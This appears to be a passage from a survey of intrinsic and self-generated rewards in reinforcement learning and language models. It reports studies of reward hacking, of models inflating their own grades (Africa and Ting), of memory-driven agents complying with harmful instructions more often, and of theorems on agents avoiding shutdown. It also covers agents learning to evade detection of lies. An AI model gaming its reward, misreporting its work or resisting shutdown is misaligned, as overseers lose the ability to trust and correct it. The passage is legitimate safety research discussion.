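V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p is the probability the model gave to each possible next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The formula gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform choice and the model's prediction. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split gives a reward of 0 bits, a 90–10 split about 0.74, and a 99–1 split about 2.33. The reward doesn't depend on whether the favoured token is right.

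Zhao and colleagues used different rewards to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests and one programming test.

| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| Matching the reference answer | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 |
| Matching the model's most common answer | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 |
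| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 |

Self-certainty came close to the reference answers in mathematics and did better in programming, although the model had trained only on mathematics.

In these runs, the reward came from the current version of the model. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer, the model learned to exploit it after about 100 updates. It raised its score by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The researchers concluded that a scorer that changes with the model prevents this exploitation, but later studies with longer training found that it can fail too.

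### Rewarding agreement

Test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has the model answer a question many times and treats the most common answer as correct:

r = 1 if the answer matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

The method can train a model on a test's own questions because it does not need the solutions. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, while Mistral-Nemo's fell from 0.8% to zero. The trained models could also become more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which had supplied the first training labels.

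He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the risk. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best response to one round of reward, with a penalty for changing too much, is

p′ = p·k / (p·k + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and gets larger as the penalty gets weaker. With k = 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%. Real updates move only part of this distance, but in the same direction. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100%, whether or not it is correct.

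He and colleagues checked this by training a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related confidence reward. The model's top answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only three cases. In the other 22, training only made the model surer of its original answer. Yet training on problems that the model mostly got wrong could still help it solve others, because becoming surer helps wherever the model's favoured answer is right.

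### How long the gains last

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. At first, accuracy on separate tests rose as fast as it did in training with reference answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with reference answers. The reward then jumped and accuracy collapsed as the model began to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because the sampled answers to each problem all agree.

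He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They compared five rewards for confidence or agreement, using a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the same problem set. Nearly all the settings eventually failed, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates. What the model produced depended on the reward:

- A reward for the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every additional token lowers the product of the probabilities.
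- Rewards for low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly and did not collapse during the first pass through the problems.

Other models did worse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested. Majority voting helped only models with extra mathematical training. On science problems, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but collapsed after 500 updates. A Llama model that had failed with majority voting improved when the researchers first trained it on worked reasoning, especially after further training on mathematical text. How well the reward works therefore depends on abilities the model has before reinforcement learning starts.

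Several remedies delay the failure or avoid it. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near peak accuracy by checking the model against reference answers for 1% of the problems. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, as did using fixed majority labels from the original model. In Intuitor, by contrast, freezing the scorer made matters worse. A likely reason is that a frozen label rewards one particular answer, whereas a frozen scorer assigns a value to any text, so the model can learn to produce text that the scorer overrates.

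*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks answers with external tools, to stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes in each round. He and colleagues had a model check its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles in which it had to reach a target number. Such solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The checks became less accurate around update 200, as the model learned to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the puzzles.

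### Why more problems can make it worse

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems while keeping the number of updates at 600. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Training did not collapse even on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, and the model still improved on other tests.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simplified model. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, A and B, and a language model slightly favours A on half the problems and B on the other half. Training strengthens each preference, but the language model's answers also depend on parameters shared across problems, such as a general bias towards A. Suppose this bias grows slightly by chance. The language model then rewards A on more problems, which increases the bias further, until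 it answers A to everything.

The bias can only take over while the model is still unsure about individual problems. With N problems, each one gets 1/N of the training signal, so the model takes longer to become sure of its answers. The shared bias collects the signal from all the problems, and its growth rate does not depend on N. A larger set of problems therefore gives it more time to grow. The critical number of problems is approximately

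N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²·G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer, and G is smaller when the model starts more confident. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²·N·G reached about 2.6. If the model starts with a probability of 62% for its preferred answers, G is about 0.51, so collapse begins at about 500 problems for λ = 0.1 and about 125 for λ = 0.2. If the starting probability is above 79%, the simplified model never collapses.

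Ding also tested the idea in a small neural network. Removing the shared bias prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The network collapsed more often than the theory predicted. A bonus for spreading choices evenly across all answers suppressed the simple bias, but the network then failed in another way that also affected many problems at once.

### Setting its own problems

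A model can also generate its own training problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model sets programming puzzles and solves them. It might write a short program and an input, for example, and then have to predict the output. Python runs the program to find the right answer, so the reward for solving is external. The reward for setting a problem depends on s, the share of the model's own attempts that succeed:

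r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The reward for a problem is 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts, 0.125 if it solves it seven times, and zero if it always or never solves it. After training, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points higher on average across programming and mathematics.

The rewards for setting problems are the closest in this section to a curiosity bonus. He et al. describe two methods related to Absolute Zero. R-Zero gives the highest reward for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident, and CPMobius rewards changes in the solver's performance, much like Schmidhuber's learning progress. They also describe RLP, which rewards a model's reasoning for the information it provides about the next token of an ordinary text.

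These rewards can run out or encourage the wrong problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one training algorithm made the solver's answers too uniform. The solver then solved each problem either every time or never, which left no reward for setting new ones. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that problem-setting in R-Zero stagnated early in training. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that where no program can check the answers, a model tends to set familiar, tidy tasks and neglect rarer, more demanding ones.

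A program that prints a random digit is the equivalent of the noisy television. It looks like a hard but solvable problem, because a guess is right one time in ten. The problem-setter would earn about 0.9 each time it set one, and the solver would have nothing to learn. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that admits a problem only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. The table shows how accurately the model predicted the output of programs after training. Its accuracy before training was 0.14. "Python" means that the reward used the program's real output. The other rewards used either the output claimed by the problem-setter or agreement among the solver's answers.

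| Reward for setting | Reward for solving | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Python | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Python | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 |
| Claimed output | Python | Not tested | 0.006 |

Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement reached almost perfect agreement on wrong answers within about 200 updates. Solvers rewarded for matching Python's output also failed, because the training set filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous. In a simpler programming language where every output was predictable, the solvers rewarded for matching the output stayed close to their starting accuracy of 0.53 even without the filter, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 0.38 or 0.18.

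When the filter let through 5% of the faulty problems, accuracy on separate tests still held up, but the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, an early warning sign. Pu and colleagues conclude that selecting the problems matters more than designing the reward. But their filter depends on running the programs, so the experiment does not show that a model can train safely without an outside check.

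### When a model's grade is its reward

In the methods described so far, a model could raise its reward only by changing its answers or its problems. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) examines a more direct way, in which the model gives itself a higher grade.

Africa and Ting first give a formal condition under which tampering is the best policy. Rewards range from 0 to 1 and depend on what the agent observes, which may differ from the true state of the task. The condition has three parts:

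- One action always produces an observed reward of 1.
- This action is available in every state.
- No action aimed at the task has an expected reward above some limit r_task, which is less than 1.

An agent that always tampers has a return of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. An agent that works on the task for one step and then acts optimally has a return of at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ), so the return from always tampering is higher by at least 1 − r_task. With γ = 0.99 and r_task = 0.8, the two returns are 100 and at most 99.8.

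A model that grades itself meets this condition if its grade is its reward and honest grades average less than 1. It can write any answer and award itself full marks. The proof covers the best policy, so Africa and Ting ran an experiment to see what models learn in practice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries by comparing their wording with that of a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

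| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | True score |
| Honest | Yes | True score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of letting the grade determine the reward.

The effect was largest for summaries. In the selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grades exceeded true scores by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition. For film reviews, the excess was about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition. In the honest condition, it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic.

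Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the inflation but left the model overconfident about its summaries. Part of the remaining gap between its grades and its ROUGE scores may come from ROUGE itself, which can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. The low true scores in the selfgrade condition have a simpler explanation than tampering, since nothing in the reward encouraged good answers. Mistral inflated its grades but still answered 75% of the arithmetic problems correctly.

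The researchers had made the grade part of every response, so the models did not have to discover a way to tamper. The experiment shows that training strengthens tampering when it increases the reward. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist the incentive or exploit it more subtly. A model that understands how people use its grades might also inflate them to influence a decision about its deployment, even if the grades don't affect its reward.

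### Safety after learning from experience

Agents can also become less safe by learning from their own experience, even without rewarding themselves. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save notes on past tasks and look up relevant notes when they start a new task. The language model's weights stay fixed, so no reward trains it.

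The agents built their memories from harmless tasks alone. The researchers then gave them harmful instructions and measured how often the agents carried them out. The table shows these percentages for four of the seven models, on one test with a web browser and one in a simulated household.

| Model | Browser, before | Browser, after | Household, before | Household, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
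| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 61.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 77.0 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

The rate rose for all seven models on all three tests. When agents kept adding to their memory during use, the rate rose quickly and did not return to its original level.

Zhao and colleagues found that the notes made agents more inclined to act when they should have refused, because they described how to complete tasks. Retrieving more notes made the problem worse. Prompt length alone did not explain the effect. In one test, GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks rose from 37% to 51% with the notes, but only to 38% with equally long instructions in their place. Adding examples of refusals to the memory reduced harmful behaviour, but also led agents to refuse harmless requests.

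These figures measure the effect of self-generated data, so they cannot show how a self-generated reward affects safety. Absolute Zero does use such a reward, for setting problems, but provides much less evidence. Zhao, Wu and colleagues report that a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". They give a single example, which does not establish whether the reward for setting problems caused the reasoning.

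## Whether curiosity and control become lasting goals

Designers often reduce the weight of an intrinsic reward to zero before training ends, and a finished agent may receive no reward at all, but the behaviour that the reward trained can continue. If the agent still pursues novelty or control for its own sake, at the expense of its task, training has left it with a goal its designers did not intend.

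Suppose designers train the maze robot with a bonus for visiting new squares, then use it to deliver office mail without the bonus. On its first day, it takes a detour through an unfamiliar corridor. This could be a habit that a little more training would remove. A lasting goal would produce more flexible behaviour. For example, the robot might find another way into an unfamiliar room after someone locked the door, or leave mail undelivered to go there.

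### How a means could become an end

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use "intrinsification" to mean the process by which an instrumental goal becomes a terminal one. Their main example is money. People are not born wanting it, but having money usually coincides with getting things they want. The brain comes to associate the two, until money alone can trigger its reward system. In experiments with adults, receiving money activated this system much as pleasant tastes and smells do.

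Hendrycks and colleagues think the same could happen to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. If some condition often accompanied success, the agent might begin to seek that condition even when it no longer helped. They worry most about power, because it helps with so many tasks. An agent that intrinsified power would want control in general, beyond the kinds its task required. They call their discussion of goal drift the most speculative part of their overview.

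The brain experiments support only part of this argument. They show that money can act as a reward, but not that people would still want it if it bought nothing, because money remains useful. Barto noted that a learned reward stops motivating animals unless it is regularly paired with the original reward.

In artificial agents, curiosity and control could either become lasting goals or fade. Suppose an agent values holding a key at 5 because keys lead to a prize, and the designers then remove the prize. If training continues, and each key moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards zero, the estimate falls to about 0.6 after 20 keys. If training has stopped, the estimate stays at 5 and the agent keeps collecting keys. Hendrycks and colleagues associate goal drift with agents that continue to learn during use. Continued learning lets an agent acquire new goals, but it can also weaken old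 ones that no longer lead to reward.

A 2022 experiment resembled the example with the keys. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so picking up every key was useful. In test mazes with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. This is evidence that a trained policy can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. It does not show whether the preference would survive further training in the new mazes.

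Designers reward curiosity directly, so it needs no such association. Pathak and colleagues' curious Super Mario agent kept its behaviour when moved to a new level, but lost it after further training there with almost no reward.

### Drifting motives and drifting concepts

Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, distinguish two ways in which learning can change what an agent pursues. In motivation drift, the agent comes to value different things, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the agent keeps its goal but changes its understanding of the world, so the goal applies to different things. For example, someone who wants to protect pets may start protecting cows after deciding that cows count as pets.

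Intrinsification is a form of motivation drift. Designers could try to prevent it by fixing the agent's goals and having it work out each time which actions achieve them, so that something that merely predicted success could never become a goal. However, the agent could still misinterpret a fixed goal. If a programmer defined a diamond as a particular arrangement of carbon atoms, the agent might misapply the definition after learning about quarks. An agent whose goal is to make people happy might start with ordinary kindness and later conclude that forcibly giving them heroin works better.

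Herd and colleagues suspect that the associations that cause motivation drift also partly protect people from representation drift. A Christian who loses their faith often still believes in helping the poor, because helping has acquired a value of its own. If this is right, preventing one kind of drift makes the other worse. Herd and colleagues think that having an agent check its interpretation with a carefully chosen group of people is moderately promising, though the agent could also misinterpret that instruction.

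They support the trade-off with reasoning and human examples, not with experiments on artificial agents. Still, many curiosity and impact rewards are vulnerable to representation drift. RIDE's encoder keeps changing during training, so opening the same door can earn a different reward later, even though the reward formula is the same.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

An agent may also seek control without ever being rewarded for it, because control helps it reach its goal. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do it if someone destroys the robot, so it has a reason to protect itself even without a survival instinct. They also describe an OpenAI experiment with simulated hide-and-seek, in which hiders rewarded only for staying hidden learned to build shelters from movable objects.

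Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a state as the average success an agent could have from there, over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average over R of (V_R(s) − R(s))

V_R(s) is the highest return an agent can get from state s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent receives whatever it does next. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a reward for one step.

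Suppose a robot must turn left or right. Turning left leads to a dead end, where it will stay forever. Turning right leads to a junction, where it can wait or enter any of three rooms that have no way out. Each place has an unknown reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The table compares the dead end with the junction and includes the one-step empowerment of each.

| Place | Places where the robot can settle | Power | Empowerment (bits) |
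|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Junction | 4 | 0.8 | 2 |

The power of the junction is 0.8 because that is the average of the highest of four random rewards. If γ is close to 1, the robot should turn towards the place with the highest reward. Four of the five places are on the right, so turning right is best for 80% of reward functions. The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Suppose an agent stays in one state for ever once it is switched off, but could otherwise settle in any of 99 others. Avoiding shutdown is then best for 99% of reward functions.

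The theorems start from any reward function, random or not, and shuffle its rewards among the states. If the options that one choice leaves open include a copy of the options that another leaves open, the first choice is at least as good as the second for at least half of the shuffled versions.

These results assume that the agent knows which state it is in, that the number of states is finite, that the agent follows the best possible policy, and that the reward depends only on the state. If designers could reward the robot for how it acts, such as for stopping whenever someone tells it to, counting the places where it could end up would no longer determine what is best.

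The count also gives every shuffled version of a reward function equal weight, but designers choose rewards for a purpose and training favours some behaviours over others. A tendency across all possible rewards therefore does not give the probability that a particular trained agent will seek power. Turner has argued that trained agents need not maximise reward, which is a further objection to his own theorems. In 2024, he wrote that he sometimes imagined retracting the paper because it might mislead people into treating optimal policies as a guide to what reinforcement learning produces.

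Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, 2022) replaced the assumption of optimality with a weaker condition, roughly that changing an agent's settings can redirect it towards many different outcomes. *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, 2023) considered only agents whose learned goals fit the rewards they received in training. It proved that such an agent would probably avoid being switched off in a new situation, under simplifying assumptions about how it acquired its goal.

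The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the broader claim in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards choices that leave more options open later, leave less to chance and preserve their present desires, but have no general bias towards acquiring resources or protecting themselves. He judged that these results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

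### When control is only a means

In the junction example, a robot rewarded for reaching a particular room turns right, enters the room and permanently loses its other options, because it needed control only to reach its goal. A robot rewarded for empowerment also turns right, but it then waits at the junction forever, because entering any room would reduce its empowerment to zero. Predicting this behaviour requires no theorem about typical goals, since the designers have made control the goal.

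The difference affects how much control an agent would try to obtain. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an agent with a simple, easily achieved task may gain little from more control over its surroundings, while one pursuing an ambitious goal with little supervision has more reason to seek power. When empowerment is the reward, no task determines how much control is enough.

A robot may gather tools because it needs them for a task or because it values being able to use them, and observers may find it hard to tell which while the task is under way. The clearest test is whether the robot holds on to control when doing so no longer serves the task. The agents in Crafter and the block worlds had no separate task, so they can't be tested this way.

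### Does powerful learning need a curiosity drive?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects capable reinforcement learning agents to need a curiosity reward during training. He thinks a search over reward functions like the one evolution carried out would almost certainly find curiosity, because it is simple and useful, and he believes it is innate even in animals much simpler than humans. He doubts that engineers will run such a search and expects them to write curiosity into the reward by hand, as some already do.

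Byrnes thinks this makes alignment, the problem of getting an agent to pursue what people intend, harder. An agent that is curious for its own sake may satisfy its curiosity at people's expense. He imagines one deciding whether to rescue him from a fire, torn between his welfare and its interest in how people behave when they burn. As in the conflict between the prize and a bonus per step, the outcome depends on how much weight each has.

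Jacob Cannell, who also draws on neuroscience, thinks that human-level learning in complex environments depends on curiosity, empowerment or something similar, because the real world provides few explicit rewards. Most long-term goals require knowledge and control in the short term, so an agent that pursues these will learn much of what it needs for almost any goal. Cannell does not consider such an agent safe. He would use the intrinsic drives to get learning started, together with something like altruism, and not as the agent's only or final goal.

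Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how many separate drives are necessary. Byrnes thinks an agent can work out that control is useful, so it does not need a reward for it. He would instead add a drive to pay attention to people and their language, because curiosity alone does not point an agent towards anything in particular. A curious agent could spend its time studying clouds, pebbles or the endless patterns a very simple program can generate. Cannell thinks empowerment is the more basic drive and explains much of human behaviour, including how quickly people learn to value money and status.

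Experiments support the more modest part of these claims. Random network distillation helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, where task rewards are rare, but did not help on average across the Atari games that Chen and colleagues tested. These results come from small agents in games, so they cannot show what more capable agents require.

Language models are evidence that not every capable AI system needs curiosity rewards. In the usual published methods, they learn mostly by predicting text and then from rewards for completing tasks, and they have become highly capable without a separate bonus for novelty. But the text includes what people discovered by exploring, so the models may have benefited from human curiosity without needing their own.

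A comment on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a post by Nate Soares, argues that a kitten has to play because it cannot inherit an adult cat's skills, whereas a robot cat can receive a copy of a trained network. A large group of robots could also explore without any of them being curious, if each acted on a different hypothesis, however unlikely, and all of them learned from the results. Another commenter objects that this does not explain how an agent becomes intelligent enough to plan its own learning. Rewarding curiosity is an effective way to develop that intelligence, so powerful AI systems will probably have curiosity drives unless their designers try to avoid them.

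### Replacing curiosity with a calculation

Soares separates three things that people call curiosity: an experience they value for itself, a drive that evolution gave them, and the behaviour of investigating what they do not understand. An effective agent needs the behaviour, but this does not mean it will have the drive or value the experience.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky propose that a superintelligent agent could instead calculate the value of information. This value is how much knowing something would improve the agent's choices.

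Suppose a robot has time to enter only one of two corridors, and one of them contains a prize worth 10 points. It can first read a sign that reveals the right corridor, but it loses 1 point for doing so. If both corridors are equally likely, guessing earns 5 points on average and reading the sign earns 9, so the robot should read it. If the robot is already 95% sure, guessing earns 9.5 on average, so it should skip the sign. Another sign gives the colour of a carpet upstairs. This sign has no value to the robot because neither colour would change its choice, but an agent rewarded for information gain would still earn 1 bit for reading it if two colours were equally likely.

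An obvious objection is that nobody can calculate the benefit of some discoveries in advance. A person might dig up an odd patch of earth out of curiosity and find treasure. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that an agent could learn from such cases which kinds of oddity are worth investigating when doing so takes little effort, and could refine this policy faster than evolution refined human instincts. They also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned, since people long accepted the story that Thor threw lightning bolts, and many students find the more useful mathematical explanation dull.

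They make a similar argument about boredom. An agent whose only goal was to eat tasty cheesecake might explore thoroughly without valuing variety. It might use the resources of a whole galaxy to test every plausible recipe, but once further tests promised almost no improvement, it would eat the best one forever.

Byrnes accepts that calculation can eventually replace a curiosity drive. He compares the drive to a rule that a chess program must protect its queen. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, became very strong without such a rule because it could learn when the queen mattered. People, too, read boring books when they need the information. Once an agent can reason this way, he thinks designers might be able to switch off its curiosity reward without making it less capable.

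Byrnes is mainly describing what an agent needs while it learns, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky are describing what a superintelligence would use afterwards. It is harder to say whether a drive installed in training would disappear in between. Soares and Yudkowsky think an agent might well replace it with calculation, because that is more efficient and does not waste time on useless puzzles.

This is plausible if the agent values curiosity only as a means. If it values discovery for itself, Soares and Yudkowsky's own reasoning suggests the opposite. They argue that an agent whose only goal was to make titanium cubes would refuse to become a happiness-seeker, because it would judge the change by the number of cubes. Likewise, an agent that wanted discoveries should refuse to give up wanting them. Soares and Yudkowsky allow for this, noting that language models may acquire some instrumental strategies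 as terminal values, and that an agent rewarded early on for exploring might develop lasting instincts of its own, though probably not human ones.

A drive might also survive because it saves computation. Herd and colleagues note that predicting the consequences of every action takes far more computation than learning which situations have led to reward before. Evaluating every possible line of thought this way would be slower still. They suggest a compromise in which learned associations guide an agent's thoughts, but the agent makes a full prediction before important actions. Such an agent could keep something like curiosity in its thinking even if calculation determined what it did. This part of the dispute rests on argument, since it is unknown how much computation these predictions would take in a superintelligent agent.

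### Would a curious AI want to keep people?

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. When he presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity".

Musk returned to the idea in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in August 2026 and released on 20 October. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report, he doubted that people could control digital intelligence a million times greater than biological intelligence. He hoped that AI would be as truth-seeking and curious as possible. He thought an AI that was curious about life and the universe might prefer to see humanity continue to develop and spread to other planets. He added that AI might have little interest in ruling people, just as people generally do not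 go into the forest to manage chimpanzees' lives.

An edited Chinese translation of the same interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), includes Musk's reasons for stressing truth. He warned that training a model to accept contradictory statements could drive it into a kind of madness. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had to take the crew to their destination while hiding the purpose of the mission. It could satisfy both orders by delivering the crew dead. This is an argument against giving an AI conflicting instructions, but it does not explain why a curious AI would keep people alive.

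Soares answers the general argument in a footnote to his post, without mentioning Musk. He writes that keeping people around is not the most effective or efficient way to satisfy a drive for curiosity. This objection also applies to the 2023 version, in which Musk compared humanity with its absence. An AI with limited resources would compare humanity with everything else it could study or build using the same energy and matter. People could be more interesting than an empty planet and still less interesting than the best alternative.

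The outcome would also depend on which kind of curiosity the AI had. An agent rewarded for information gain would lose interest in people as it learned to understand them. One rewarded for prediction error might prefer watching unpredictable static to watching any civilisation. One rewarded for novelty could find it in a disaster as easily as in progress. None of these rewards contains a term for people's welfare, and an AI might learn most about people from experiments that harmed them, as Byrnes's example of the fire suggests.

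Musk's comparison with chimpanzees is not very reassuring either. People have studied chimpanzees and sometimes protected them, but have also used them in laboratory experiments. Chimpanzees are now endangered, partly because people have cleared their forests for other purposes. Curiosity has given some people a reason to preserve chimpanzees, but that reason has not outweighed people's other goals.

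A weaker version of Musk's claim, that curiosity might be one reason among several for an AI to preserve humanity, is harder to dismiss, and Musk described curiosity's effect only as a possibility. One commenter who disagreed with Byrnes argued that a curious AI would consider more ways to rescue someone from a fire. Byrnes replied that this would make a rescue more likely to succeed only if the AI already wanted to attempt one.

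No one has tested Musk's prediction or the replies to it on an AI capable of making such a choice. The noisy-TV experiments are evidence against assuming that a curious system will value what people find interesting. On 1 December 2026, Musk proposed a different aim in an interview translated in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He said AI could be made to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, which would focus it on people's options rather than its own curiosity.

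### A field of reward function design

Byrnes wants researchers to treat the choice of reward as a field of its own. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may contain only a few paragraphs on what to reward, with the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can reverse what an agent learns. For example, a program like AlphaZero would become superhumanly good at losing if its designers swapped the rewards for winning and losing.

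Byrnes is mainly concerned about rewards that depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and its results. If designers try to penalise lying, they can penalise only the lies they detect, so the agent receives the same feedback as if they were penalising getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying. Curiosity rewards are among the few existing rewards that depend on what happens inside the agent, such as its prediction errors. They show that designers can build rewards of this kind, but not that such rewards are safe.

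Byrnes uses human compassion as a better model. People can feel distress at the thought of a distant friend's suffering, even when nobody would know if they ignored it. He proposes that the brain learns to recognise other people when they are present and stops updating this ability when they are absent, so it can respond to thoughts about absent people without learning that their suffering has no consequences. A similar pause in an AI's learning might protect a good goal from later training. Byrnes warns that it could also preserve a bad goal, or leave the agent to extend an unfinished one to situations its designers never considered. His account of compassion is a hypothesis, and he does not claim to have found a reward function that would make a powerful agent safe.

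One reader asked in the comments whether neuroscientists agree that the brain has a reward function. Byrnes acknowledged that this is controversial and that the answer depends partly on how broadly one defines reinforcement learning. For his proposal to work, human compassion must arise from something that engineers could reproduce as a reward, but the brain need not match today's algorithms.

Another reader suggested simulating many agents and searching automatically for rewards that make them cooperate. Byrnes agreed that some settings would have to be found by trial and error, since even useful human drives cause problems when they are too strong or too weak. But a search cannot succeed if every reward function it considers is dangerous. Agents raised together in a simulation might also come to care about each other but remain indifferent to people.

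A third asked how the proposal relates to existing methods in which an AI infers a person's aims from behaviour. Byrnes doubts that these methods solve the problems that concern him most. An agent that builds its own model of the world has to identify which parts of that model represent a person or a person's wishes, a problem closely related to representation drift. He is also unsure that a superintelligence would be safe if it adopted whatever one person currently wants.

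The commenter also suggested using goals that have been mathematically modified so that an agent accepts being switched off or has no reason to deceive its monitors, but acknowledged that this works only if the agent maximises the reward it is given. Byrnes replied that specifying what an agent should want is a different problem from writing a reward that will make it want that, and that training may still produce another goal. He added that if designers could express the right goal perfectly in code, they might do better to build it directly into the agent's planner and leave out the reward.

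## Penalising side effects and empowering people instead

An impact reward is higher when an agent changes its surroundings more, and an empowerment reward is higher when the agent can control more of what happens next. One line of safety research instead penalises the agent for its impact, and another rewards it for increasing a person's control.

### From an impact reward to an impact penalty

The simplest impact penalty would be the RIDE reward with its sign reversed. RIDE compares each state with the one before it, so this penalty would apply to almost every step a robot took. If the robot knocked over a stack of boxes, it would be penalised again for putting them back.

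Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead compare the current state s with a baseline state s′, which represents the world without the agent's interference:

r = task reward − β·d(s; s′)

The deviation d measures how far s is from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised. The penalty discourages side effects without forbidding them, because some are necessary. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, but it can cross a room without breaking a vase. If designers choose β well, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking into it, while the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette.

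One possible d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

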